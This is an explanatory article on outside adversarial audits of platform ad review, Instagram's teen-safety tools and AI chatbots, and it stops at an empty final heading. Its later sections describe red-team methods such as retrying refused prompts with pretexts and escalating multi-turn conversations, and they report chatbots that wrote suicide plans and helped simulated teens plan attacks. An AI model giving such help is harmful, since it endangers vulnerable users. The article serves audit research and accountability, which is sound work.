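# Outside adversarial audits of platform review systems and AI models: consent, disclosure and limits on harm

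## What is an outside adversarial audit?

An outside adversarial audit is a test of a company's safeguards in which people the company does not control submit material that the safeguards should refuse. Campaign groups, academics and journalists run these audits. Most test either the review systems that platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube use to keep forbidden ads and posts from the public, or AI models that developers have trained to decline certain requests. Often the company learns of the test only when the auditors ask it for comment.

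In May 2024, a few weeks before the European Parliament elections, the campaign group Global Witness ran a test that followed the usual steps of an outside adversarial audit. Its staff wrote 16 short pieces of election disinformation for voters in Ireland, including a report that polling stations would close because of disease and instructions to vote by text message. They turned each into a plain video and submitted all 16 as ads to TikTok, YouTube and X. They set the publication date far ahead so that no ad could go live by accident, allowed at least 48 hours for review, recorded each decision and withdrew the ads. TikTok approved all 16, YouTube approved two and X approved none.

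Each of the 16 ads was a violating submission, an item that breaks a stated rule and is sent in by auditors to test whether review catches it. The approval rate is the share of violating submissions that get through, which was 100% for TikTok and 12.5% for YouTube. Some audits also include control items, which obey the rules and show how often the system refuses things it should allow. This audit had no control items, so although X blocked all 16 ads, the results don't show whether it would also have blocked an honest one.

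### Review before and after publication

In content review, a company uses software, people or both to check ads, apps or posts against its rules. Companies check ads before the public can see them, a stage called pre-publication review. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* outlines the process for Facebook and Instagram. Review starts automatically before an ad runs and usually ends within 24 hours. Automated tools do most of the work and may examine the ad's images, text and targeting, as well as the web page it links to. Meta rejects an ad that breaks a rule and may restrict the account behind it.

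Later moderation consists of the further checks, user reports and removals that happen after an item goes live. Meta can review a running ad again at any time. TikTok told Global Witness that it may review an ad again when the ad reaches a certain number of views, when users report it, or when the company samples it at random.

Meta runs software over an ordinary post when someone publishes it and passes unclear cases to people. An auditor therefore has no long, safe wait between the decision on a post and its publication, so auditors submit ads even when they care about posts. Global Witness gave this reason for using ads in a South African test of hate speech against women journalists, and described pre-publication review as the platforms' "first line of defence". The method also works only if the auditor can see the platform's decision. In that test, X left the ads marked "scheduled",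 and Global Witness had to run further trials to find out whether X had reviewed anything.

An approved ad shows how ad review handled it, but only hints at how the platform would have treated the same words in a post, or the ad after an hour in public. Companies raise this objection, and Global Witness tried to address it in 2024 by letting one mild ad, "It's an election year!", run on TikTok, which bans political advertising. The ad drew more than 12,000 impressions in under an hour. This one harmless slogan is weak evidence of how TikTok would treat a dangerous ad once live, but a stronger test would have meant showing false voting instructions to real voters.

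Some testers let questionable material run. In December 2025, Reuters (2025) published a reporter's account of placing scam-like ads with Meta. Within 20 minutes, the ads' status began to change from "In Review" to "Active", and after four days they had received more than 100 clicks.

### The same test on an AI model

Auditors of an AI model submit prompts instead of ads and check whether the model refuses them. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes such a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten popular chatbots for help planning violence. Eight were willing to assist, while Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. The researchers used test accounts, which auditors create to play a role such as a teenager or an advertiser.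 According to International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, they had one account in the United States and one in Ireland and collected more than 700 responses.

Auditing an AI model is much like auditing a platform's review system, but one difference is that the auditor has to judge the outcome instead of reading it off a dashboard. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of conversation from an earlier CCDH test of ChatGPT and found that the chatbot typically warned against a risky activity, then supplied a detailed plan for it anyway. The auditor has to decide whether that counts as a refusal. CCDH's researchers classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. Unlike TikTok's 16 out of 16, that figure depends on how the researchers defined "dangerous".

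The potential harm also changes. A chatbot's answer appears only on the tester's screen, so there is no publication to cancel. The risk comes from what the answer contains and what the auditors do with it afterwards.

### Four arrangements

Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. People use the word for work that differs widely in who chooses the test, who grants access to the system, and who decides whether to make the results public.

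| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | The company | The company | The company |
| Invited external testing | The company and the testers, on agreed terms | The company, to testers it has picked | Depends on the agreement |
| Outside adversarial audit | The auditors | Nobody in particular; the auditors sign up like any customer | The auditors |
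| Observational audit | The auditors | The company, through what it leaves in public view | The auditors |

In internal red-teaming, a company uses its own staff or contractors it directs. In invited external testing, the company chooses outsiders to do the testing. An audit by an outside firm is therefore not necessarily an outside audit. Fortune (2025), for instance, mentions that Meta itself commissioned an external audit from a firm called Propellerfish Group in connection with fraudulent advertising.

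An outside auditor can sign up for a service like any other customer, but that doesn't give them permission to test it. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the terms of service of several leading AI developers often forbade the research that independent evaluation requires, and that a developer could close a researcher's account or go to court. Only a fairly small group selected by the companies had legal authorisation. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies for a safe harbor, a promise (or, in other proposals, a law) that protects good-faith testers from bans, lawsuits or prosecution.

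In an observational audit, researchers study material that is already public and submit none of their own. They usually use a database such as Meta's Ad Library, where anyone can search the ads now running on Facebook and Instagram. This lets them document material that no auditor could lawfully submit, as the Tech Transparency Project did in *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026). However, they depend on what the company keeps available. Meta stores political and social-issue ads for seven years but removes most other American ads from the library when they stop running.

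Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026) describes both approaches. Britain's financial regulator counted 1,052 ads for high-risk financial products that unauthorised advertisers had posted on Meta's platforms in one week. Separately, a reporter wrote a suspicious ad teasing returns of 10% a week and tried to place it in two countries. Meta approved it for Britain, where the reporter soon pulled it, and blocked it in Australia, where the company faces fines for failing to detect scams. The regulator counted ads that had reached the public, but Reuters could not find out how many such ads ran in total, and nobody outside Meta knows how many it stopped. The reporter's test shows exactly what Meta did with a known ad, once in each country.

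### Why auditors conceal the test

People who know that a test is under way can prepare for it. Some of the best evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters (2025) obtained. In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta realised that they were searching the Ad Library as what one document called a "simple test" of its performance. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users of the library searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. By the end they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later used the tactic in other markets.

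Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that this was misleading, because an ad that staff delete from the library also disappears from the platform. The deletions did remove real scams. But they followed the regulators' search terms, so the search results improved faster than the platform as a whole, and a regulator could not have known this from the results. The Japanese regulators were only observing ads. The danger is at least as great for an auditor who submits them, because a company that knew which account the 16 ads would come from could send them to its most careful moderators.

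Auditors use test accounts, give false impressions of who they are, and tell the company afterwards. The problem is that this can affect individual employees. TikTok explained the Irish result by saying that its software had correctly flagged all 16 ads as possible violations, but a single human moderator had then approved them. TikTok added that the moderator "has since received retraining". The moderator, whom Global Witness never met, had taken part in its test without knowing it and had to answer for the result at work.

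Fewer people may be in that position in future. Meta has cited more than 15,000 reviewers worldwide, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company will cut back on outside moderation contractors and rely more on AI systems. Auditors still cannot tell in advance whether software or a person will judge a given item.

### Consent, risk and ethics boards

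Medicine and psychology had rules for research on people long before platforms existed. The usual reference in the United States is the Belmont Report of 1979. A working group led by David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted it for computing in *The Menlo Report* (2012).

The central idea is informed consent, in which researchers accurately describe the project and its risks, and subjects agree to take part or decline. The working group broke this into notice, comprehension and voluntariness, meaning that people must receive the information, understand it, and be free to refuse or to leave later without penalty. A hidden test of a moderator does not meet the notice requirement because the moderator is not told about it.

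Consent is not always compulsory, however. An ethics board, which in American universities is an institutional review board (IRB), can grant a waiver of consent under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human research. It must find that four conditions hold:

- the research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
- the waiver will not harm their rights and welfare;
- the research could not practicably go ahead without it;
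- where appropriate, the subjects will receive further information afterwards.

The third condition is the auditor's argument for secrecy, written as a regulation. The fourth usually requires a debriefing in studies that involve deception, which is difficult for an auditor who cannot find out which moderator handled the ads.

Under the Common Rule, as quoted in CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"*, research is minimal risk when the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. The page also raises the question of whose daily life the rule means. This matters here because a moderator may read threats and abuse all day and an ordinary user may not.

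Many auditors do not have to follow these rules. Federally funded research requires IRB review, but the Menlo group noted that many computing researchers either did not know of the requirement or believed that they were not studying human subjects. The requirement mostly does not apply to campaign groups and newsrooms, which rely on their own standards. For example, the Reuters reporter who placed the scam-like ads turned down extra versions that Meta's software suggested, partly because some of their claims would have broken Reuters' policy against false statements.

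### The four Menlo principles

*The Menlo Report* keeps the three Belmont principles and adds a fourth. It also proposes changing the initial test from whether a study has human subjects, as in the Common Rule, to whether the research could harm people, whoever or whatever its target is. Under the Common Rule's test, an auditor can reply that the subject is a piece of software.

Informed consent is based on the principle of respect for persons. The Menlo Report extends this principle to people who are affected by the research but are not its targets. In an audit, these people include the moderator and any user who might see a test ad.

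Beneficence means doing no harm. In practice, it means systematically assessing risks and benefits, then reducing the risks and increasing the benefits. The group did not require researchers to remove every risk, and warned that trying to do so would stifle useful work. Only benefits to society count, not benefits to the researcher's career or, arguably, to a campaign. A simple way to apply the principle is to withdraw an ad before publication.

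Justice concerns who carries the burden, so researchers should not single people out arbitrarily or because they are easy to reach. The group applied the same principle to publishing security flaws, since attackers may exploit a published flaw before developers can fix it. In coordinated disclosure, the common response to this problem, the finder tells the company first and publishes after the company has had time to fix the flaw.

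The added principle is respect for law and public interest. Researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply to their work, be open about their methods and results, and be accountable for their actions. The contracts include acceptable-use policies, so researchers have some ethical reason to follow a platform's terms of service. The group also lists platform owners among the parties whose interests researchers must consider, though it allows that organisations may warrant different treatment from individuals. Where laws conflict with one another or with the public interest, it expects researchers to justify their choice ethically and accept the consequences.

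## What have tests of advertising review and platform safety tools found?

Since 2022 Global Witness has run nearly the same test of ad review in several countries, so its results are easier to compare than most. Other groups have run similar tests in Australia, Germany and Brazil. In September 2025, child-safety campaigners and computer scientists published a different sort of audit, which tested the tools Instagram offers to protect teenagers.

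### How Global Witness builds a test

Testers first choose a published rule that the ad will clearly break. If the violation were debatable, an approval might only mean that a moderator had read the rule differently. A test of several platforms needs ads that break the rules of all of them. TikTok bans political advertising, so even an ad that makes only true statements about an election breaks its rules. Facebook and YouTube accepted political ads when Global Witness began its tests, so an ad for them had to contain something they prohibited, such as a false voting date.

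Staff then write the text from material already in circulation. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research team, ran a test with Global Witness before the 2022 US midterm elections. According to its report, *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S* (2022), the themes came from falsehoods that federal agencies and civil society groups had already identified. For the South African test of hate speech against women journalists, Global Witness and the Legal Resources Centre, a public interest law centre, took real abuse and corrected its grammar so that nobody could mistake the meaning.

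In countries with several languages, testers then translate the ads. The South African test had ten ads, each in English, Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, making 40 for each platform. Because the content is the same in every language, testers can see whether review works worse in one language than in another.

The testers turn each text into a simple video or image and submit it from a new account. In the American tests, they did not declare the ads as political and skipped the identity checks that Meta and Google require of political advertisers. They schedule each ad far ahead, record the company's decision, delete the ad and ask the company for comment, as they did in the Irish test of May 2024.

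Ads give testers a safe wait before publication. They are also nearly always subject to stricter company policies than ordinary posts, as Ortutay (2024) points out in *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation*. These stricter policies and the ads' blatant wording should make the test easy for platforms to pass. In two tests in the autumn of 2024, Global Witness made it somewhat harder by lightly disguising the spelling of key words, as people trying to avoid automated filters often do.

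### The results from 2022 to 2024

The table shows how many violating submissions each platform approved. An empty cell means that Global Witness reported no result for that platform.

| Place and date | TikTok | YouTube | Facebook | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2022 | | all | all, then 20–50% on a retest | |
| United States, October 2022 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20, then 7 of 20 | |
| South Africa, 2023 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
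| India, 2024 | | all | | |
| Ireland, May 2024 | 16 of 16 | 2 of 16 | | 0 of 16 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | | |
| United States, September 2024 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8, with 4 perhaps never reviewed | 1 of 8 | |
| Ireland, November 2024, in English | 3 of 14 | | | |
| Ireland, November 2024, in Irish | 8 of 14 | | | |

The 2022 American test used ten ads in English and ten in Spanish, aimed at five states with close races. Half gave false information about the election, and half tried to discredit the electoral process. TikTok rejected one ad in each language, both about a supposed COVID-19 vaccination requirement for voters. YouTube rejected half the ads within a day and the rest within a few days. It also banned the channel that hosted the videos, but the testers' Google Ads account stayed open.

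Facebook's results were less consistent. In the first round, with ads sent from the United Kingdom, it approved three in English and two in Spanish. Two days later the testers sent the ads again from the United States through a different account, and Facebook approved two in English and five in Spanish. The first round alone would have suggested that Facebook handled Spanish slightly better than English. In both rounds it approved an English ad falsely claiming that the election date had changed, but it rejected the claim in Spanish. Because the testers had changed both the account and the country, they couldn't tell whether either change affected the results or whether Facebook's review simply varied from day to day.

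Meta replied that the findings "were based on a very small sample of ads" and did not represent the number of political ads it reviews every day. It added that it has several layers of checks, both before and after an ad goes live. Small samples do make the results of these tests less certain, for passes as well as failures. TikTok said that it prohibits election misinformation and paid political advertising, and that it valued feedback from NGOs and academics. Google did not respond.

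In Brazil that August, Facebook had approved every election disinformation ad. Global Witness told the company, tested again, and found that Facebook still approved between 20% and 50% of the ads. YouTube also approved every ad in Brazil, but it approved none in an American test run at the same time with very similar falsehoods. Since the testers changed little besides the country, this is the best evidence in the series that a company's enforcement can depend on the country. Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads* adds that Facebook had also approved every hate speech ad in tests in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kenya.

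### Software, moderators and the South African ads

The South African ads called women journalists vermin or prostitutes and urged people to beat or kill them. Meta and TikTok approved all 40 within 24 hours. YouTube also approved them all but gave 21 a "limited" status, meaning it considered them suitable for only some audiences. X halted two of the English ads.

Meta acknowledged that the ads broke its rules and said it could review an ad more than once because "both machines and people make mistakes". Global Witness noted that Meta had said much the same after earlier tests in Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. Occasional mistakes are a poor explanation for 40 approvals out of 40. Google and X did not respond.

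TikTok gave a more specific explanation, saying that its software had correctly flagged the ads but a human moderator had then overruled it. It also said that its moderators spoke all four languages in the test. It gave almost the same account of the Irish ads in May 2024, when it blamed one moderator for all 16 approvals.

Global Witness had concluded from its test in South Africa that automated moderation was "not fit for purpose" and that platforms should invest more in people. If TikTok's account is right, its software worked correctly and human moderators reversed its decisions, so hiring more moderators would not necessarily help. Outside auditors cannot verify this account because they see only the final decision.

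### Passes and retests in 2024

After the Irish test in May, Global Witness (2024) submitted a complaint to the European Union's regulator under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce risks to elections. TikTok said it had changed how it moderated ads that might be political.

TikTok did much better before the 2024 British general election. Global Witness and Democracy for Sale submitted four ads each to TikTok and YouTube, from Brazil, Denmark, Kenya and the United Kingdom. One ad came from an invented "UK Election Authority" and threatened voters whose driving licences lacked a nonexistent logo. Both platforms rejected the ads or suspended the accounts. Global Witness (2024) called the result encouraging, but the test used only four ads. The suspensions are also hard to interpret, because they may have been based on the sender as well as the text.

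The American test in September 2024 covered TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Facebook approved one ad of eight, which claimed that only people with a valid driving licence could vote. TikTok approved four. Oremus (2024) reported that TikTok rejected the ads that named a candidate and approved those that didn't, including some meant to stop people voting. TikTok may have been screening for politicians' names. With eight ads that is only a guess, but it would explain how TikTok could ban all political advertising and still approve false instructions about how to vote.

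Reporters gave different accounts of YouTube's performance. Ortutay wrote that YouTube had approved four ads but let none of them publish. Oremus wrote that YouTube had rejected four and paused the account until the testers proved their identity, and so never reviewed the other four. Both reported that the testers refused to supply identification, and that nobody knows whether the remaining ads would have run if they had. A Google spokesman said that the company's measures "helped us appropriately block this account from running ads". Blocking the account is a fair defence against an anonymous advertiser, but the test does not show what YouTube would have done with four false ads from a verified one.

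TikTok's spokesman said the first stage of moderation had approved the four ads by mistake, but that they "did not run on our platform". They did not run because Global Witness deleted them. Meta called the test "extremely limited in scope" and said it was continually improving its enforcement. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told Oremus that the test was useful for showing whether platforms recognise an ad as political. She thought it could not show how well they judge the content, because many platforms don't check for content violations before an ad runs.

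Ireland then called a snap general election, and Global Witness used it to test whether TikTok's changes had worked. It wrote 14 new falsehoods, translated them into Irish and disguised some of the spelling. As the table shows, TikTok approved three of the English ads. In May it had approved all 16, which used plain spelling, so its review of English ads seems to have improved. Global Witness added Irish, which it had not tested in May, because TikTok reported that it had no moderators dedicated to the language. TikTok approved eight of the Irish ads, including the three claims it had approved in English.

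Global Witness' *TikTok still approving election disinformation ads in Ireland* (2024) also describes a live test. The group submitted an ad in both languages that gave the correct election date. TikTok's rules forbid such an ad, but it could not mislead anyone. TikTok approved the Irish version and let it run. TikTok confirmed that all of the November ads broke its rules and said it had looked into why some had got through. It repeated that an ad may face further review once it is live. In May, Global Witness had paid £10 to run its harmless election slogan, according to NDTV's *TikTok Fails 'Disinformation Test' Ahead Of European Union Polls*.

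Global Witness believes its tests show that platforms enforce their rules more in Europe and the United States than in Africa, Asia and South America. YouTube's results fit this pattern well, since it approved all the ads in Brazil, India and South Africa and few or none in the United States, Ireland and Britain. But TikTok approved 90% of the ads in the United States in 2022 and all of them in Ireland in May 2024, which doesn't fit the pattern.

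Global Witness also believes repeated testing pushes companies to improve. Facebook in Brazil and TikTok in Ireland both did better after the group told them of a failure. The Irish case is more persuasive because the falsehoods were new, so TikTok could not have passed simply by blocking the old ones. But the improvement may have come partly from closer attention to Irish elections, and nobody ran the same test for comparison in a country Global Witness had not tested before.

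### Tests by other groups, and the position in 2026

Reset.Tech Australia submitted ten ads containing election misinformation to TikTok in 2023. TikTok approved seven, rejected one and did not review the last two after that rejection. The group also found that Facebook seemed to rely entirely on advertisers to declare whether their ads were political.

Just before the German federal election of February 2025, the campaign group Ekō submitted ten ads to Meta and ten to X. The ads called for immigrants to be imprisoned or murdered and for mosques to be burned, and included AI-generated pictures of burning synagogues and the inside of a gas chamber. Much of this was probably illegal in Germany. heise online's *Before the election* reports that Meta approved five of the ads within 12 hours and that X approved all ten. Ekō withdrew the ads before anyone saw them and sent its results to the European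 Commission.

X had blocked all 16 Irish ads nine months earlier. Its standards may have slipped, or it may treat false voting information more strictly than hatred, as its South African result suggests. The two tests differ in country, subject and testers, so they can't show which explanation is right.

In August 2026 Amnesty International published a test of Facebook before Brazil's presidential election. Its researchers first studied Portuguese-language posts from January to May to find falsehoods that were circulating. They then wrote 14 ads containing disinformation and one neutral ad as a control. Seven of the false ads made misleading claims about candidates and electoral institutions, such as allegations of fraud. The other seven gave wrong information about when or how to vote, or who was standing. The researchers submitted all 15 ads from London, through an account that had not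 completed Meta's identity check, and scheduled them for a later date so they could cancel them before they ran.

Facebook approved eight of the 14 false ads. It stopped the other six and the neutral ad because they appeared to concern politics and the account had no verified owner. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) acknowledges that the notices don't show how Facebook would have judged the same ads from a verified account. Without the neutral ad as a control, a reader might have credited Facebook with catching six falsehoods. Its review had in fact sorted the ads by subject, and even on that basis it missed more than half of the false ones. Harbath drew a similar distinction in 2024. However, Facebook stopped seven ads even though none had been declared political, so it no longer seemed to rely entirely on advertisers' honesty, as it had in the Australian test.

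Facebook stopped five of the seven ads that attacked political opponents but let through three of the four that called for the army to take power. Amnesty International thought this meant Facebook was better at spotting the first kind, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. Eight out of 14 is an improvement on 2022, when Facebook approved every disinformation ad in Global Witness's first Brazilian test, though the ads and the tester were different. Amnesty wrote to Meta on 21 July and had received no reply when it published.

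Google and Meta phased out political advertising in the European Union in the autumn of 2025. EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* reports that most major political advertisers then disappeared from their platforms. Some pro-government actors in Hungary kept trying to get ads past the filters, and sometimes succeeded. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) also found systemic failures in how platforms enforced their political advertising rules around Hungary's April 2026 election. Because almost any election ad now breaks the rules on Facebook and YouTube in the EU, an auditor can test them there with a true and harmless election notice, as Global Witness did with TikTok.

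These ad tests reveal little about what happens to material after publication, because the testers let only a few harmless ads run. Testers can study later moderation without publishing anything harmful by reporting items that other people have already posted. Science Feedback and Fundación Maldita.es, which are both fact-checking organisations, did this with over 300 French and Spanish videos that spread misinformation about the climate. According to Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* (2026), YouTube never answered, and TikTok restricted only a small minority of the videos and reversed none of its decisions on appeal. Companies often cite user reports as a second check after ad review. The study covered videos rather than ads, but its results give little reason to expect user reports to catch what ad review misses.

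### The audit of Instagram's teen safety tools

Meta launched Instagram Teen Accounts in September 2024 and enrolled teenagers automatically. The accounts are private by default, limit who can send messages, and apply the strictest setting for sensitive content. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the protections. A year after the launch, Fairplay and other groups published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, which tested whether these protections and older Instagram safety tools worked as Meta had said.

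Fairplay is an American children's advocacy group. Its partners included Cybersecurity for Democracy and two organisations founded by bereaved parents, the Molly Rose Foundation in Britain and ParentsSOS in the United States. Arturo Béjar, who led safety engineering at Facebook until 2015 and later became a whistleblower, started the project. Fairplay used the results to argue for new legislation. Cybersecurity for Democracy has a policy of not endorsing laws and did not help write the section on legislation.

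The researchers began with a page on Meta's website that lists 53 safety features for teenagers and parents. The page turned out to be a list of announcements, and some of the tools no longer existed. The researchers excluded four items that were not mainly about safety and two that they could not have tested without uploading harmful content, which left 47.

For each tool they wrote a scenario: what should trigger it, which accounts would take part, and what Instagram ought to do. They then acted out the scenario with three kinds of test account:

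- a teenager's account, with the default settings that a child would have on a new phone, which explored the app and sometimes tried to get round the restrictions;
- a parent's account with supervision of the teenager's;
- a hostile account, belonging to an adult or another teenager, which tried to reach or harass the teenager.

The researchers tested the teenagers' accounts when they were new and again after two weeks, since Instagram's recommendations change with use. They recorded their screens and repeated some trials. They sent the harassment only between test accounts, so no real child received it.

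### How the researchers rated the tools

The researchers rated each tool red, yellow or green. Red meant that Meta had removed the tool, or that a user could get round it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort. Yellow meant that the tool worked as described but reduced harm instead of preventing it, did nothing for the safety of the wider community, or was off until the user found it and turned it on. Green meant that the tool worked, prevented harm, benefited the community and was on by default.

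The testers rated 30 tools red, nine yellow and eight green. Of the 24 tools against unwanted contact and bullying, 13 were red. According to Fairplay, nine of the red tools never activated during testing and seemed to be discontinued, and users could easily get around another 20. These two groups account for 29 of the 30 red tools.

Some of the failures were very simple. In one anti-bullying test, Instagram delivered an extremely abusive message from one teenager's account to another without a warning. Search blocks for self-harm and eating disorders caught only particular phrases, and when testers typed part of a phrase, Instagram's suggestions led them to accounts with the forbidden material. The "Take a Break" reminder, which Meta had promoted for years, was no longer in the settings.

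Other tools worked better. Parents had to approve changes to a child's settings, and "Quiet Mode" muted notifications at night. But a teenager who wanted notifications only of messages from people they knew had to change 50 settings on ten screens. Meta also appears to have fixed one serious fault during the study. In March 2025 an adult's account could message a teenager who did not follow it. By the summer it could not, although conversations the testers had already started stayed open.

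### Who checked the results, and how Meta replied

Béjar ran the first tests in March 2025. Cybersecurity for Democracy worked with him on a second round in June and July, and its co-director, Northeastern University professor Laura Edelson, oversaw a review of the findings. News reports described this as corroboration by Northeastern researchers. *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens* (Hendrix, 2025) introduces both Edelson and Béjar as study authors, so the check was a useful second look by specialists but came from within the project.

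In the more independent check, Reuters ran its own tests and confirmed some of the findings, Jeff Horwitz reported. In one test, a trivial variation on a blocked search term brought up anorexia-related content on a teenager's test account. Reuters also saw internal documents in which Meta's safety staff warned that the company had failed to maintain its systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content. Few outside audits get this kind of support, because it requires someone to leak the company's records.

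Meta rejected the study. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Horwitz that it "repeatedly misrepresents our efforts to empower parents and protect teens" and called some of its appraisals "dangerously misleading". He said that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. This could be true even if most of the tools are as weak as the testers found, because a few working defaults, such as private accounts, might account for much of the benefit. Fairplay says the study did not measure how often teenagers come to harm.

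Meta also complained that the researchers had rated many tools on what they wanted the tools to do, not on what Meta had promised. First Amendment Watch gives the example of a feature that lets users hide comments manually. The researchers agreed that it worked as described, but faulted it for leaving the work to the victim and for not letting users give a reason.

The objection is partly right. Under the published rubric, a yellow tool works as described, so 17 of the 47 tools did what Meta said, not just the eight rated green. But the objection applies much less to the 30 red ratings. A filter that lets through the phrases it is supposed to catch and a reminder that no longer exists both fail to do what Meta described.

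In October 2025 Instagram announced that it would model Teen Accounts on the PG-13 film rating and give parents more control over teenagers' use of its AI characters. TIME had already reported on a second study that cast doubt on the existing protections. Edelson told Hendrix that Meta's plans were mostly about content and gave users no way to know whether the changes would work. She said that, as a parent, she would rather have a guarantee that the current tools would improve before Meta added new ones.

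## How do outsiders test AI models?

Auditors can test AI models with many of the methods used to test ad review, and some of the work is easier. They have no ad to cancel before it is published, and they can send the same prompt again a minute later in a new conversation, whereas an advertiser who keeps resubmitting a rejected ad may lose the account.

Outsiders can struggle to know what their test covered. Developers can change a model, or the app around it, without telling anyone, and many offer the same model through several products with different safeguards. Answers also vary from one run to the next. An auditor's decisions about which product to test, how many times to repeat each prompt and how to grade the answers can greatly change the failure rate.

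### A test of ChatGPT with teenage accounts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes the ChatGPT test that produced 1,200 responses. The test had two parts because there are two main ways to reach a commercial model. Ordinary users open the app or website, while software developers use the developer interface, or API, which lets a program send thousands of prompts and collect the answers.

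For the first part, CCDH's researchers invented three American 13-year-olds: a depressed girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. For each teenager, they registered a free ChatGPT account and wrote 20 prompts. They then worked through the prompts in conversations of up to two hours, took up ChatGPT's own suggestions along the way, and recorded their screens. When ChatGPT refused, they tried again with a simple pretext.

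The researchers labelled an answer harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, and recorded how many minutes after registration it came. The first harmful answer came after two minutes for the depressed girl and for the boy, and after 20 minutes for the girl who wanted to lose weight. ChatGPT had written a suicide plan after 65 minutes and goodbye notes after 72. These times depend partly on when the researchers asked each question.

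In the second part, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times. They labelled the 1,200 responses by hand and judged 638 of them, or 53%, harmful. Of the harmful responses, 297 also offered a follow-up, such as a personalised diet plan.

An API request doesn't include a user's registered age, so only the wording of a prompt could indicate that a child was asking. The 53% therefore describes how the model answered these questions from anyone, while the evidence about accounts registered to 13-year-olds comes from the recorded conversations.

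OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was still refining ChatGPT. Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, wrote in the report's introduction that the failures were deliberately designed features of the system. The test can't support that claim because it recorded ChatGPT's answers and contains no evidence about what OpenAI's designers intended.

The researchers also tested the sign-up process. ChatGPT accepted the dates of birth they entered without checking them and never asked for proof of a parent's permission, which OpenAI's terms required. Accounts like these show what happens to a child who is honest about being 13. A child who enters an earlier year of birth looks like an adult to the company, so auditors need a second set of accounts, with that earlier year, to find out what that child would see.

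### Choosing the harm and the wording

Developers work harder on some dangers than on others, so a test's result depends on which harms the testers choose. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tests chatbots with accounts modelled on teenagers. Robbie Torney told a US Senate committee that the group did this work with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). In a November 2025 assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, Common Sense Media (2025) found that the chatbots had become significantly better at responding to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently missed the warning signs of other conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. If the testers had sent only explicit prompts about suicide and self-harm, they would have reported mostly progress.

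The testers used teen accounts and turned on teen protections where available. This is a sensible way to test what a careful family would get, but it makes the four products harder to rank. A chatbot may do badly because its model is weak or because its developer offers no teenage mode. An engineer would care about the difference, though parents may not.

Auditors must also decide whether to ask a model for harmful content openly or to disguise the request with an invented excuse or a fictional setting. Plain requests show what an ordinary user gets, while disguised requests show what a determined user could get and usually produce more failures. If an auditor combines the two in one failure rate, readers can't tell how hard a user would have to try to get a harmful answer.

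Disguising a harmful request also makes grading harder, because the excuse can change what the right answer is. A pupil who really is preparing a talk on drug abuse should be able to learn something about drugs. Control items with a clearly legitimate purpose show whether the model refuses only harmful requests or everything on the subject.

### Ten chatbots and conversations about violence

The CCDH and CNN test of ten chatbots, published in 2026, used conversations of several turns. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* describes 18 scenarios involving school shootings, bombings and assassinations, in which a distressed teenager moved gradually towards planning an attack. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the researchers included clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks and the vocabulary of misogynist online forums.

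The build-up matters because the later questions may be innocent on their own. Many people ask for a map of a school or for advice about a rifle. The chatbot should refuse because of what the user has already written, and a test made of single prompts would miss whether it does, unless each prompt stated the plan. But conversations are hard to standardise. The tester's next question can depend on the chatbot's last reply, so two chatbots may be asked different questions.

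Engadget reported that about 75% of responses across all ten chatbots gave help and 12% discouraged the user. Results varied widely by chatbot. Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude refused in 49 of 72 cases, as Gizmodo reported. The researchers also found seven cases in which Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence, including a suggestion to beat up a US senator.

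Meta told CNN that it had put a "fix" in place, and Microsoft said that new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, according to MobileSyrup. Neither company disputed the findings in its reply. Gizmodo thought the study was limited in scope and statistical rigour. The study had 72 cases for each chatbot, an average of four per scenario, so the criticism is fair for close comparisons between products but matters much less for the gap between Claude and Perplexity.

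### Tests with ordinary questions

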